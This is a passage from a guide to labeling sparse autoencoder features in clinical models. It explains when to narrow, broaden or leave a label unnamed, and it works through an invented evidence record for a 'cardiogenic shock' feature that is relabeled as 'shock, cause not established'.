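| Keep unnamed | The feature behaves consistently across sites, but no label passes | Report its number, example cases and measured associations |

A broader word can make the claim weaker, such as "shock" instead of "cardiogenic shock". Other labels need a restriction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes a feature that fires mainly on rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s, so "rear landing gear" would be too broad.

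Rejecting a label doesn't remove the feature from the model. If a risk score depends on a feature that varies with the scanner, the hospital needs to know that more than it needs a list of diagnoses. Unnamed features can matter just as much, which is why 1,979 of them were kept in the Gleason grading network.

### A record for each label

Whatever the team decides, it should record the evidence for that decision, so that anyone who sees the label later knows what claims the label can support. This invented example is for a feature first labeled "cardiogenic shock".

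| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 412 of 2,048, layer 6, second training run |
| Counts as firing | Activation above 0.5 |
| Automatic label | "Cardiogenic shock", written from 20 patients at one hospital |
| Definition used | The cardiology panel's written definition, fixed before the search |
| Firing on new patients | 46 of 50 with cardiogenic shock, 41 of 50 with septic shock, 2 of 100 with neither |
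| Predictions from the automatic label | 153 of 200 right, but only 9 of the 50 for septic shock |
| Expert objections | One of three doctors: the data include no ultrasound or measurement of the heart's output, so they can't establish the cause |
| Artifact check | Same result for 97 of 100 records after converting the lactate units and reordering the notes |
| Second hospital | Fires on 80% of patients in shock, compared with 87% at the first |
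| Effect on the model | Setting the feature to zero changed the predicted risk of death no more than removing similar random features did |
| Decision | Narrow |
| New label | "Shock, cause not established" |
| Predictions from the new label | 183 of 200 right, on patients not used before |
| Suitable use | Finding similar patients for review |
| Unsuitable use | Diagnosing the type of shock, or explaining a patient's risk score |
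| Check again | After retraining the SAE, changing the record system or adding a hospital |
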